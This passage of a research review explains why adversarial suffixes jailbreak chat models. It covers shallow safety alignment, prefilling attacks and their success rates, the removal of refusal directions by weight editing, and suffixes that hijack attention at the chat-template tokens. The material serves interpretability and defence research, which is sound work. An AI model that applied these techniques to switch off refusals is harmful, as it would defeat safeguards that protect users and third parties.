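To predict whether an attack will work, we would need to measure the margin M and the push K before anyone tries it. At present we infer them from whether the model complied, which makes the inequality true by construction. The word "conflict" can also mislead, because the objectives compete during training, whereas during an attack the weights are fixed and nothing rewards or penalises the model. Saying that one objective outweighed another then only means that compliance became more probable than refusal, which is what we set out to explain. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of GPT-4 or Claude, and acknowledge that they could offer only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

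Examining the internals of open models could help test these hypotheses. If objectives compete, the model should still represent the request as harmful while some other influence prevents the refusal. The representation of harm may be weak or missing if the safety training does not generalize to the input. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) looked for competing objectives in Vicuna 13B by comparing internal directions for harmfulness and helpfulness, but the set-up did not allow a definite conclusion.

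Other evidence is mixed on whether jailbreaks change the model's internal judgement that a request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examines adversarial suffixes, persuasion and handwritten templates, and finds that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal without reversing that judgement, although persuasion sometimes did reverse it. *JailbreakLens* (2024) concludes instead that jailbreaks work mainly by making the model treat a harmful prompt as safe. Its evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to tell safe prompts from harmful ones.

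The two papers may partly be measuring different things. In ordinary requests, harm and refusal nearly always occur together, so a probe trained on such requests could be detecting either. If it detects refusal, it will classify a successful jailbreak as safe even when the model still represents the request as harmful.

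## Is it enough that the suffix forces an agreeable opening?

A suffix may only have to change the first few words of the answer. Compliant answers to very different requests start in much the same way, and so do refusals. If safety training mainly determines whether the model opens by agreeing or refusing, a string that forces an agreeable opening would work on any subject. This is the simplest explanation of universality, and Zou and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they designed GCG's loss.

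*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence. It calls safety training shallow if it changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of the answer.

### Where safety training changes the predictions

Chat models' opening words are stereotyped. Qi's team gave two chat models the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. On ordinary requests, instruction training had led Llama-2 to assign similarly high probability to stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!"

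A refusing opening can prevent most harmful answers even in a model with no safety training. The researchers took the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which have had no such training, wrote the first words of each answer and let the model continue. With no words supplied, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma to 85.4%. When the answer began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learnt in pretraining that text that begins by declining seldom turns into instructions. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first words of its answers.

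To find out whether it had done so, Qi's team compared each chat model with its base model token by token. They collected a harmful answer to every request from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k, they gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, and measured how far the two predictions differed:

D_k = Σ_v p_chat(v) × log [p_chat(v) ÷ p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If the chat model puts 95% on a refusing word and 5% on an agreeing one, and the base model does the reverse, D is about 2.65. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

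Safety training may not explain all of the early difference. Qi and colleagues cite other researchers who found that differences between chat and base models fade in the same way in text unrelated to safety. In a fine-tuning experiment that isolates safety better, protecting the opening was enough to preserve most refusals. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the training heavily penalised changes to the first five tokens and lightly penalised changes to later ones, the rate rose to only 4.6%. With a light penalty at every position, it rose to 86.2%.

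### Supplying the opening

Anyone who runs an open model can write the start of its answer, and in 2024 Anthropic offered developers the same option for Claude. As an attack, this is called prefilling. It is also a useful test, because it makes the opening certain and needs no suffix. Qi's team supplied the first tokens of the harmful answers they had collected, and did the same with a version of the model that they had retrained to recover from such openings:

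| Tokens supplied | Llama-2-7B-Chat | The same model after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Five tokens were enough to produce a harmful answer to 42% of the requests. But 40 tokens still failed on 43%, even though they came from a harmful answer to the same request and so contained more than just agreement. Some of these failures may reflect strict scoring, since GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful.

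Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) supplied 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and refusals on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, including on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These figures look worse than Qi's partly because Zhang's team only searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases.

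### Why the model carries on

Wei and colleagues' competing objectives take a general form here. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the tendency of language models to continue in whatever direction the text has taken. They fed two base Llama models harmful answers and refusals, and recorded the probability of each next token. It rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, at around 0.5, for both kinds of answer. The balance at any point in an answer is

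Φ = log p(harmful continuation | request, answer so far) − log p(refusal | request, answer so far)

An agreeable opening raises Φ whether the request is about explosives or fraud, so the push towards compliance comes from ordinary language modelling and not from anything specific to the request. We can also compute Φ before seeing whether an attack works, which makes it less circular to say that one objective outweighs another.

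The same tendency helps explain why safety training stays shallow. When developers train a model on a written refusal, the correction at each token is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The correction is 0.99 for a first word that starts at 0.01, but only 0.05 for a later word already at 0.95. Lyu and colleagues prove that when the base model is nearly certain of the later tokens, training leaves its predictions there almost unchanged. Real models are less certain, with a measured probability of 0.5 that makes the correction about half its maximum, so the theorem describes a tendency in these models rather than an exact result, as the researchers acknowledge. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow training to a learning signal that weakens at later positions.

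The training data push in the same direction. People don't naturally write answers that begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful beginning, so the reward model has nothing to penalise. The probability of a harmful answer is

p(first token) × p(rest of the answer | first token)

and training can bring this close to zero through the first factor alone, leaving the second as high as it was.

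### Asking for the opening, and getting it in vain

Asking GPT-3.5 for an agreeable opening worked far less often than adding a suffix, and Zou and colleagues found the same on most other models. On GPT-4, the request raised the success rate from 8.0% with no attack to 13.1%, while single suffixes reached 29% to 35%. On PaLM-2, the request never worked, while suffixes succeeded 32% to 36% of the time. The request matched the suffixes only on Pythia-12B, an open model, where both had success rates near 100%.

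This comparison is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, because the researchers counted harmful answers, not agreeable openings. A model told to begin with "Sure" can ignore the instruction and refuse from the first word. The comparison therefore suggests that a suffix is better than an instruction at producing the opening, but it doesn't show whether the opening, once produced, is enough to get a harmful answer.

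In some of the failed attacks on Gemma 2 2B that Ben-Tov and colleagues recorded, the model agreed and then refused, as in "Sure, I'll help you. I cannot." An agreeable opening can therefore fail, though we can't tell from such examples how often. This opening also lacks the restatement of the request that GCG's target includes, and a fuller one might have prevented the refusal. Qi's failures with 40 supplied tokens are harder to explain this way. Ben-Tov's team also found that many suffixes raise the success rate even when the opening is already supplied, which shouldn't happen if all they did was secure the opening.

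### Training models to recover

A sharper test is to train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training text was an ordinary refusal; otherwise, it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's usefulness, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

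They then searched for new GCG suffixes on each model, using 50 requests per search. Because some runs failed, they ran every search ten times and averaged the three best. On HEx-PHI, the suffixes succeeded 36.5% of the time on the original model and 18.4% on the retrained one. On AdvBench, the rates were 65.6% and 19.0%. Suffixes were clearly weaker after the deeper training, but their success rate fell by only about 50% to 70%, while that of supplied openings fell by over 90%.

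That difference matters because of a simple bound. Leaving aside harmful answers that skip the agreeable opening,

p(harmful answer) = p(opening) × p(harmful answer | opening)

If a suffix only makes an agreeable opening more likely, its success rate can't exceed the rate at which the model complies after such an opening. When researchers supplied the opening themselves, the retrained model complied with at most 4.5% of requests, yet suffixes succeeded on 18.4% of the same requests. Averaging the best runs doesn't explain the gap, because the limit applies even to a perfect suffix. The system text doesn't explain it either, because the researchers left it out when supplying openings, which usually makes the attack stronger. The openings that suffixes produce may differ from the supplied ones, and recovery training may have covered them less well. Unless that difference is large, the suffixes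 must also have influenced what the model wrote after the opening.

Greater depth may not have caused the whole drop in GCG's success. Half the recovery examples were ordinary refusals, and more training on those might also have helped. Lyu and colleagues tested extra training on refusals alone, and supplied openings still worked 75% to 84% of the time, but they give no GCG result for that model. When they trained Llama-2 to recover from harmful text anywhere in an answer, GCG's success on 200 HarmBench requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. Arditi and colleagues list the same 34.5% for suffixes tailored to each request, so this was probably not a test of a single shared string.

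Other recent work shows that shallowness depends on how developers train a model:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training material. Its average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 rises from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resist supplied openings better.
- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before answering. The effect of training is then greatest around the point of decision, not at the first few tokens.
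- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and reports a large difference from the base model throughout the response to harmful requests.

Recovery training has limits. Zhang and colleagues found that a version of Gemma 2 9B with this training refused 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, compared with about 1% or less for the ordinary version. But AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 94% of requests to the recovery-trained version, compared with 92% for the ordinary one. Fifty steps of harmless fine-tuning also cut the recovery-trained version's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

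The same team inserted the chat-template tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of harmful answers, and the model often then refused. On Claude Sonnet 4, this restored the refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. A model that carries on with a harmful answer can therefore still refuse, but it seems to use that ability mainly at the start of a turn.

### How much of universality is left over

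For ordinary chat models, the agreeable opening could account for much of the measured success. GCG's 36.5% success rate on HEx-PHI is below the 42% to 57% that supplied openings achieved on the same requests. On AdvBench, refusals fell below 10% when 25 tokens were supplied, so the opening could plausibly account for even the 84% that Zou's shared suffix reached on Llama-2. Shallow training also explains why a suffix search can have nearly the same goal for every request.

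This doesn't explain how one string can force an agreeable opening for so many requests. Experiments in which researchers write the opening themselves skip this step, because a suffix has to make the model produce those words. A model with shallow safety training could still choose its first word by a different mechanism for each subject, such as one for explosives and another for fraud. Each suffix would then work well, but only on particular subjects.

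Shallow safety training also does not explain why some suffixes work on far more requests than others, since the model and its training are the same for all of them. The explanation must further assume that, before the model produces its first word, its choice between refusing and complying depends on something that different requests have in common.

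## Do refusals of different requests share one internal mechanism?

One suffix could easily work on unrelated requests if the model computed all its refusals in much the same way. The best-known evidence that it does is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Later researchers have found more structure than a single direction, but nothing like a separate refusal mechanism for every topic.

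### One direction in 13 models

We can treat an activation as a point in a space with a thousand or more dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the chat-template tokens, just before the answer begins. At a given layer and token, the direction is the difference between two averages:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

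This gives one candidate for each combination of layer and chat-template token. The researchers tried the candidates on other requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

Let r̂ be r rescaled to length 1. The projection of an activation x on the direction is r̂ · x, a single number that measures how far x extends that way. To remove the direction, the researchers subtracted this component at every layer and every token:

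x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

To add the direction, they used x′ = x + r at one layer.

Removing the direction made the models give harmful answers to many requests they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Editing the weights so that the model can never produce the direction has the same effect as removing it while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues made this edit to six Llama-2 and Qwen models and tested them on 159 HarmBench requests. Without a system prompt, the edited models gave harmful answers to between 61% and 80% of the requests. With the default system prompt, the Qwen models gave harmful answers about as often, but the rates for the three Llama-2 models fell to between 4% and 23%, so something other than this direction still protected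 Llama-2. The edit barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

The experiment is good evidence of a shared mechanism because the direction removed is an average. Suppose every request had its own refusal signal, equally strong and at right angles to all the others. The average over 128 requests would contain only 1/128 of each signal, and removing its direction would weaken each by less than 1%. If there were instead one signal for each of seven topics, removing the average direction would weaken each by about 14%. But removing the average direction undid most refusals in many of the models, including refusals of requests that were not used to compute it.

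Arditi and colleagues note that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They present their result as a proof that such a direction exists, and don't claim that their method is the best way to find it.

### What a shared threshold predicts

Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's projection on the refusal direction exceeds 3. Three requests have projections of 8, 6 and 5, and a suffix subtracts 4 from each:

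| Request | Projection without the suffix | Projection with the suffix | Response with the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 8 | 4 | Refusal |
| Fraud | 6 | 2 | Answer |
| Defamation | 5 | 1 | Answer |

The suffix works on two unrelated requests without containing anything about fraud or defamation. The model still refuses the first request, although the suffix pushed it just as far. If refusals share one mechanism, we should therefore expect that one suffix can work on many requests without working on all of them.

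The margin M(r) from the conflict account is now the projection minus 3, so the three margins are 5, 3 and 2, and the push K is 4. Researchers can measure the projection before they try any attack, instead of inferring the margin from the outcome. A real model will not have such a sharp threshold, but requests with higher projections should still be harder to unlock.

The example also shows how suffixes of the same kind can differ widely in universality. A suffix that subtracts 1 would unlock nothing, one that subtracts 2.5 would unlock only the defamation request, and one that subtracts 5.5 would unlock all three. If many requests have similar margins, a suffix that subtracts slightly more can unlock many of them at once.

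A stricter prediction is that a stronger suffix should unlock every request that a weaker one does, plus others. If two suffixes often each unlock requests that the other doesn't, a single direction and a uniform push cannot be the whole explanation.

Requests might also have refusal directions that are similar but not identical. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A push of 4 along one direction lowers the projection on another by 4 times the cosine. Suppose the suffix pushes along a direction learnt from some other topic, and our three requests have a common direction of their own:

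| Cosine between the two directions | Effective push | Requests the suffix unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 | Fraud and defamation |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | Defamation only |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | None |

A suffix can therefore be universal even if refusals of different requests use different directions, but those directions must be close enough that pushing the model's activations along one also moves them along the others.

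### Several directions, but not one per topic

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, most directly challenged the idea of a single direction. They started with a random direction, rather than comparing averages, and adjusted it step by step so that removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also penalised any change that removing it caused in ordinary answers.

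They then looked for whole families of such directions. Take n directions b_1 to b_n, all at right angles to one another, and form every mixture

r = λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_n b_n, with no λ below zero

These mixtures make up a cone. The researchers looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal, and found some with up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the cones gained dimensions, although larger Qwen models could have cones with more dimensions.

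The directions in a cone might all feed into the same later computation, so a cone doesn't by itself prove that there are several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that even when two directions were at right angles, removing one could weaken the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

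The researchers found several directions that approximately pass this test and still affect refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more was more effective than removing the direction computed from averages. Removing several average-based directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is fairly strong evidence that refusal has several partly separate components.

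A suffix can suppress at least one of these components. The researchers ran GCG with an extra loss term that rewarded suppressing an independent direction, and the resulting suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did. Ordinary GCG suffixes may not suppress it.

The researchers fitted each of these directions on a broad collection of harmful requests, and each affects refusals across that range, so none is specific to one topic. This is evidence against a single mechanism, but refusals of different requests could still share several. Every search used the same example answers and refusals as targets, so the searches may have missed other kinds of mechanisms.

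The prediction about nesting changes if refusals share several components. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to more than 3. A request about explosives produces signals of 5 and 1, and a request about fraud produces signals of 1 and 5. A suffix that erases the first signal makes the model comply with only the explosives request, while one that erases the second makes it comply with only the fraud request. With more requests, both suffixes could be fairly universal and still fail on different requests.

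Some evidence from Gemma 2 2B suggests that different directions matter more for different requests. For each request, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a cone and kept the most effective. With a few tries, this produced more harmful answers than removing one direction and sampling the same number of answers. With many tries, the advantage disappeared because random variation in the answers dominated.

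### Different harms, similar refusals

A model might recognise different harms in different ways but refuse them in the same way. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests this by comparing activations at two positions, the last token of the user's message and the last chat-template token. In all three models tested, activations at the first position grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and those at the second mainly by whether the model refused. Some harmless questions contain alarming words, such as how to "strangle" financial options. When a model refused such questions, their activations usually resembled those of harmless requests at the first position and those of refused requests at the second.

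To show that the difference affects behaviour, the researchers asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction, computed at the first position, often changed the answer for a harmless prompt from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually did not. The refusal direction therefore seems to promote the wording of a refusal rather than represent harm.

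The refusal direction also varies less between topics than the harmfulness direction. In Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories of harm, while the average for the refusal direction was 0.89. A suffix that works on refusal should therefore generalise better across topics than one that works on the recognition of harm.

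A suffix also can't easily interfere with that recognition, because it comes after the request and so doesn't change anything the model has computed about harm at the request's own tokens.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) traced the connection between the two stages in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features, many of which people can interpret. For each of seven categories of harm, they picked the 20 features that mattered most for refusal. Seven features were in the top 20 for every category in Gemma 2 2B, and ten were in Llama 3.1 8B.

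Suppressing the features common to all seven categories produced many more harmful answers than suppressing the features specific to one category, even for requests from that category. On Llama, suppressing only the category-specific features had very little effect.

The specific features still contribute by helping to activate the common ones. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the specific features, the common features' activity fell by about half in both models. Suppressing a much larger set of random features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that topic-specific signs of harm feed into a shared refusal stage. A suffix that disrupts this stage can work whatever the topic.

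The method somewhat favours this conclusion. Yeo and colleagues considered only features roughly aligned with the refusal direction, so they could easily have missed a topic-specific mechanism elsewhere in the model. But this selection doesn't explain why the common features controlled refusal much better than the topic-specific ones that passed the same filter.

The common features also became less active in successful jailbreaks than in failed ones. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests in disguised and plain wording. The features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama when the disguise worked, compared with 18% and 10% when it failed. Yeo and colleagues could not get GCG to work on either model (Ben-Tov and colleagues did on Gemma 2 2B), so they used readable suffixes with words such as "fictional". Their suffix results may not apply to gibberish suffixes.

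### How far does the sharing extend?

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, incomplete questions, and tasks the model cannot do. The refusal directions for these kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

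A cosine of 0.5 can arise without any shared mechanism. Joad and colleagues computed ten of the 11 directions by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. If that average and the averages for two kinds of refused prompt are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are then sides of the triangle and have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common. The cosine of 0.89 between categories of harm in Qwen2 is well above 0.5, but many of the values here are not.

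Intervening on the directions is more informative than comparing their cosine similarities. Ten of the 11 directions, when added individually, made all three models refuse at least 85% of both harmful and harmless prompts. The remaining direction, for incomplete questions, had a weaker effect on Llama and Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control for whether the model refuses, while also affecting how it words the refusal. However, pushing a model until it refuses nearly everything can hide differences between the directions.

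Removing the directions did reveal differences. The researchers took prompts that the models had refused and counted how many no longer led to a refusal:

| Model | Direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from a mixture of all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% to 39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1% to 74% | 87% |

A direction based on one kind of refusal probably includes a lot that is specific to those prompts. Mixing prompts from different kinds of refusal averages this out and leaves more of what all refusals share. Searching for a suffix over many requests may help for a similar reason, since a suffix lowers the total loss more when its effect carries over from one request to another.

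The low figures warrant some caution. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a general safety direction made refusals of unsafe prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 14% the same direction achieved in this comparison.

A model that uses the same refusal mechanism across topics may not use it across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) finds that the refusal direction for Belarusian is close to the English one, while the directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba differ substantially. At the layer used for the comparison, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. However, the Bashkir signal peaks in later layers, so the two languages may differ partly in where the model computes refusal.

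### Can one jailbreak's vector undo another?

If jailbreaks share a mechanism, reversing the internal effect of one should also stop others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (conference version, 2026), using 26 types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, and 352 harmful requests.

For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector:

v = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

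The average covers many requests, and both activations come from the end of the instruction. The researchers then took successful jailbreaks, mostly of other types, and subtracted v while the model processed them. On four models that were easy to jailbreak, this reduced the average success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting random vectors of the same length reduced it only to between 57% and 71%.

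The vector from GCG suffixes reduced attack success to zero on the three models where the researchers could use it. Vectors from readable jailbreaks also stopped GCG attacks. In one example, a vector from prefix injection, which tells the model how to begin its response, restored a refusal that a gibberish suffix had prevented. So a readable instruction and an unreadable suffix can have related effects inside a model.

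This is weaker evidence of a common cause than it looks from the success rates. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may just push the model towards refusal, as adding the refusal direction does even when the request is a harmless one about yoga. That could stop jailbreaks that work in different ways. The subtraction also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

Two other results strengthen the case. The vectors generally pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. They were less similar to two control vectors, one from an unsuccessful jailbreak. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests also caused jailbreaks much more often than adding random vectors did, so the original vectors capture at least part of what makes the jailbreak prompts work.

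Part of that common effect seems to be a weaker representation of harm. When the researchers removed the harmfulness component from the vectors, subtracting them stopped fewer jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' success rate was 48% on Vicuna 13B, compared with 2% when the full vectors were subtracted, and 30% on Qwen 14B, compared with almost zero. On MPT 7B the rate barely changed, so subtracting the vectors must have worked mainly through something else in that model. The researchers checked the harmfulness direction by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless questions, so it may also include refusal.

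A jailbreak can weaken refusal without directly opposing the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) examines a direction for a compliant persona that suppresses refusals. Its cosine with the refusal direction is only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. A shift of 4 along the persona direction would therefore directly reduce the refusal signal by about 0.7 in Llama and 1.1 in Qwen. That is too little to explain the effect, so the persona must act mostly through computations that come before the refusal. Different jailbreaks could likewise begin by changing different computations and still weaken the same refusal stage.

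### Is this a rival to the conflict account?

Competing objectives explain why training leaves a model with tendencies both to comply and to refuse, so that a prompt can change which one prevails. The refusal direction describes where and how the model computes the balance between them for a given request. Both explanations are compatible with a suffix that makes the model comply by lowering the projection of its activations onto that direction.

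Safety training could plausibly produce a shared mechanism because the refusals it rewards mostly begin with the same few stock phrases, even though the harmful requests differ. One internal signal that leads to those phrases would be enough to refuse requests involving explosives, fraud or defamation, provided that each kind of harm could activate it. Some of that signal may exist before safety training. Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others showing that base models already refuse some requests, and that refusal directions carry over between base and chat models.

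The shared mechanism counts against the request-specific reading of the conflict account, in which each topic has its own balance of helpfulness against harm. A suffix doesn't need to overcome a separate kind of refusal for each topic. Topics can still differ in how strongly they activate the refusal signal, so the model would refuse some requests by a wider margin than others.

We can't tell from a shared mechanism alone which fault in safety training let the suffix through. The projection could fall because the suffix makes the model more inclined to follow instructions (competing objectives), or because safety training never taught the model to keep the signal high on strange input (mismatched generalization). *Understanding Jailbreak Success* offers both explanations for jailbreaks that succeed while the representation of harm remains fairly strong. Researchers would have to trace what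 lowers the projection to choose between them, since the drop itself could look the same in both cases.

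## How does a meaningless string switch refusal off?

Because a suffix comes after the request, it can weaken the refusal signal only through later tokens' attention to it. Researchers can therefore trace the suffix's influence through this attention, then block or strengthen the attention to see whether the refusal changes.

### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues studied a single suffix in Qwen 1.8B that reduced the signal along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. To find which parts of the model had stopped producing the signal, they examined the attention heads, each of which adds a vector to the activation at the last token of the prompt. They measured how far each vector extends along the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests without the suffix.

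Those heads normally attend mostly to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention moved from the request to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell steeply. Random suffixes of the same length did not cause this drop.

Arditi and colleagues observed both changes but did not intervene on attention, so they could not show that one caused the other. The arithmetic of attention makes it plausible, though. Let a_j be the attention score a head gives to token j, and v_j the head's transformed copy of that token's activation. The head's contribution to refusal is

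R = Σ_j a_j × (r̂ · v_j)

The scores in a head add up to 1, so attention to the suffix leaves less for the other tokens. Suppose the request's tokens receive 0.6 of the attention and project 10 on the refusal direction, while all other tokens project zero. R is then 6. If a suffix cuts the request's share to 0.2, R falls to 2, even if the suffix projects zero. If the suffix also receives 0.5 of the attention and projects −2, R falls to 1. A suffix can therefore lower R by drawing attention away from the request, by adding a negative projection, or both.

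Neither effect requires the suffix to mean anything. A head computes its scores by comparing a query vector q, from the later token, with a key vector k_j from each token it can attend to. Leaving out a scaling constant,

a_j = exp(q · k_j) ÷ Σ_i exp(q · k_i)

If a prompt has one request token and one suffix token, and both match the query with a score of 2, each gets half the attention. If the suffix token's score rises to 4, it gets 88% of the attention and the request token gets 12%. A search over thousands of possible tokens can find some that match very strongly, whether or not they form a sentence.

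This arithmetic also suggests why the effect should carry over from one request to another. The queries come from the chat-template tokens and the keys from the suffix, and both sets of tokens are the same whatever the user asks. The request can affect how well the queries and keys match only through information that earlier layers have carried from it to these tokens. A suffix that draws attention after a request about explosives is therefore likely to draw it after one about fraud.

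### Blocking the route

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the route directly, using their collection of single-request suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. When they prevented the chat-template tokens from attending to the suffix, the jailbreak failed, even though the tokens of the answer could still attend to it.

The block usually stopped the jailbreak even when the researchers supplied the agreeable opening themselves. The chat-template tokens must therefore pass on something that still affects the model after its first few words, which fits the earlier evidence that suffixes do more than get the model to start its reply agreeably.

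The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, known as patching. They copied the activations at the chat-template tokens from a successful jailbreak into a run where the jailbreak would otherwise have failed, and it succeeded. The suffix's effect on these few tokens is therefore close to sufficient for the jailbreak, as well as necessary.

These experiments show where the suffix acts, but not whether it lowers the refusal signal by adding something of its own or by drawing attention away from the request. Blocking attention to the suffix in the usual way would undo either effect, because the head redistributes that attention among the remaining tokens, including the request's.

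The chat-template tokens matter for refusal even without an attack. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares refusal rates on harmful requests with and without the template tokens that follow the request:

| Model | With the tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

In a normal prompt, the suffix comes immediately before tokens that are always the same and that contribute a good deal to refusal. Models still refuse most requests without these tokens, so they can also compute a refusal elsewhere.

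### Measuring how much the suffix takes over

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues needed to measure how much each one influences the chat-template tokens. Attention scores alone are a poor measure. A token can get a high score from an attention head and still contribute little, if the transformed copy that the score multiplies is small. The contributions of different tokens can also cancel out.

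Their dominance score therefore works with the vectors that attention actually adds. For a given layer and chat-template token, let c_j be the total contribution of token j, summed over the heads:

c_j = Σ_h a_hj × v_hj

where a_hj is the score head h gives to token j, and v_hj is that head's transformed copy of the token's activation. Adding up c_j over all tokens gives c, the whole output of attention at that point. Adding it up over the suffix's tokens alone gives c_suffix. The dominance score measures how far c_suffix extends in the direction of c. Expressed as a share of the whole, it is

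dominance of the suffix = (c_suffix · c) ÷ (c · c)

We can compute the same share for the request or any other part of the prompt, and the shares of all the parts add up to 1. Here is an invented example with vectors of only two numbers:

| Part of the prompt | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (4, 0) | 20 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.69 |
| Request | (1, 1) | 7 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.24 |
| Everything else | (0, 1) | 2 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.07 |
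| Whole output | (5, 2) | 1 |

A part of the prompt has a high score if its contribution is large and points in the same direction as the total. A large contribution at right angles to the total scores zero, and one that opposes the total has a negative score.

GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance, while the request's contribution shrank. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also tended to work on more requests. The correlation between a suffix's dominance and its universality was 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 0.62 at layer 21 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

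These correlations are too high to be accidents of sampling. Strings from the same search are related, so the effective sample on Gemma is smaller than 1,200. But even with only 300 independent suffixes, one for each search, a correlation of 0.55 would have a margin of error of only about 0.08. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in universality goes with dominance, about 30% on Gemma and 38% on Qwen, so two suffixes with the same dominance can still differ a lot in universality.

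Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the correlation between universality and hijacking persisted when they looked only at attempts that ended in refusal. Suffixes that work on many requests hijack strongly even on the requests where they fail, so the hijacking seems to come from the string rather than the outcome. This check was needed because a model that is about to comply, for whatever reason, might draw less on the request just before it responds. More universal suffixes succeed more often, so they would then score higher on dominance even if hijacking didn't help them succeed.

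### Weakening and strengthening the hijacking

A correlation could also arise because some third property makes a string both dominant and universal. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore intervened on the hijacking itself by damping the strongest contributions to the chat-template tokens while the model processed the prompt. Attack success fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models they tested, with little loss of general usefulness.

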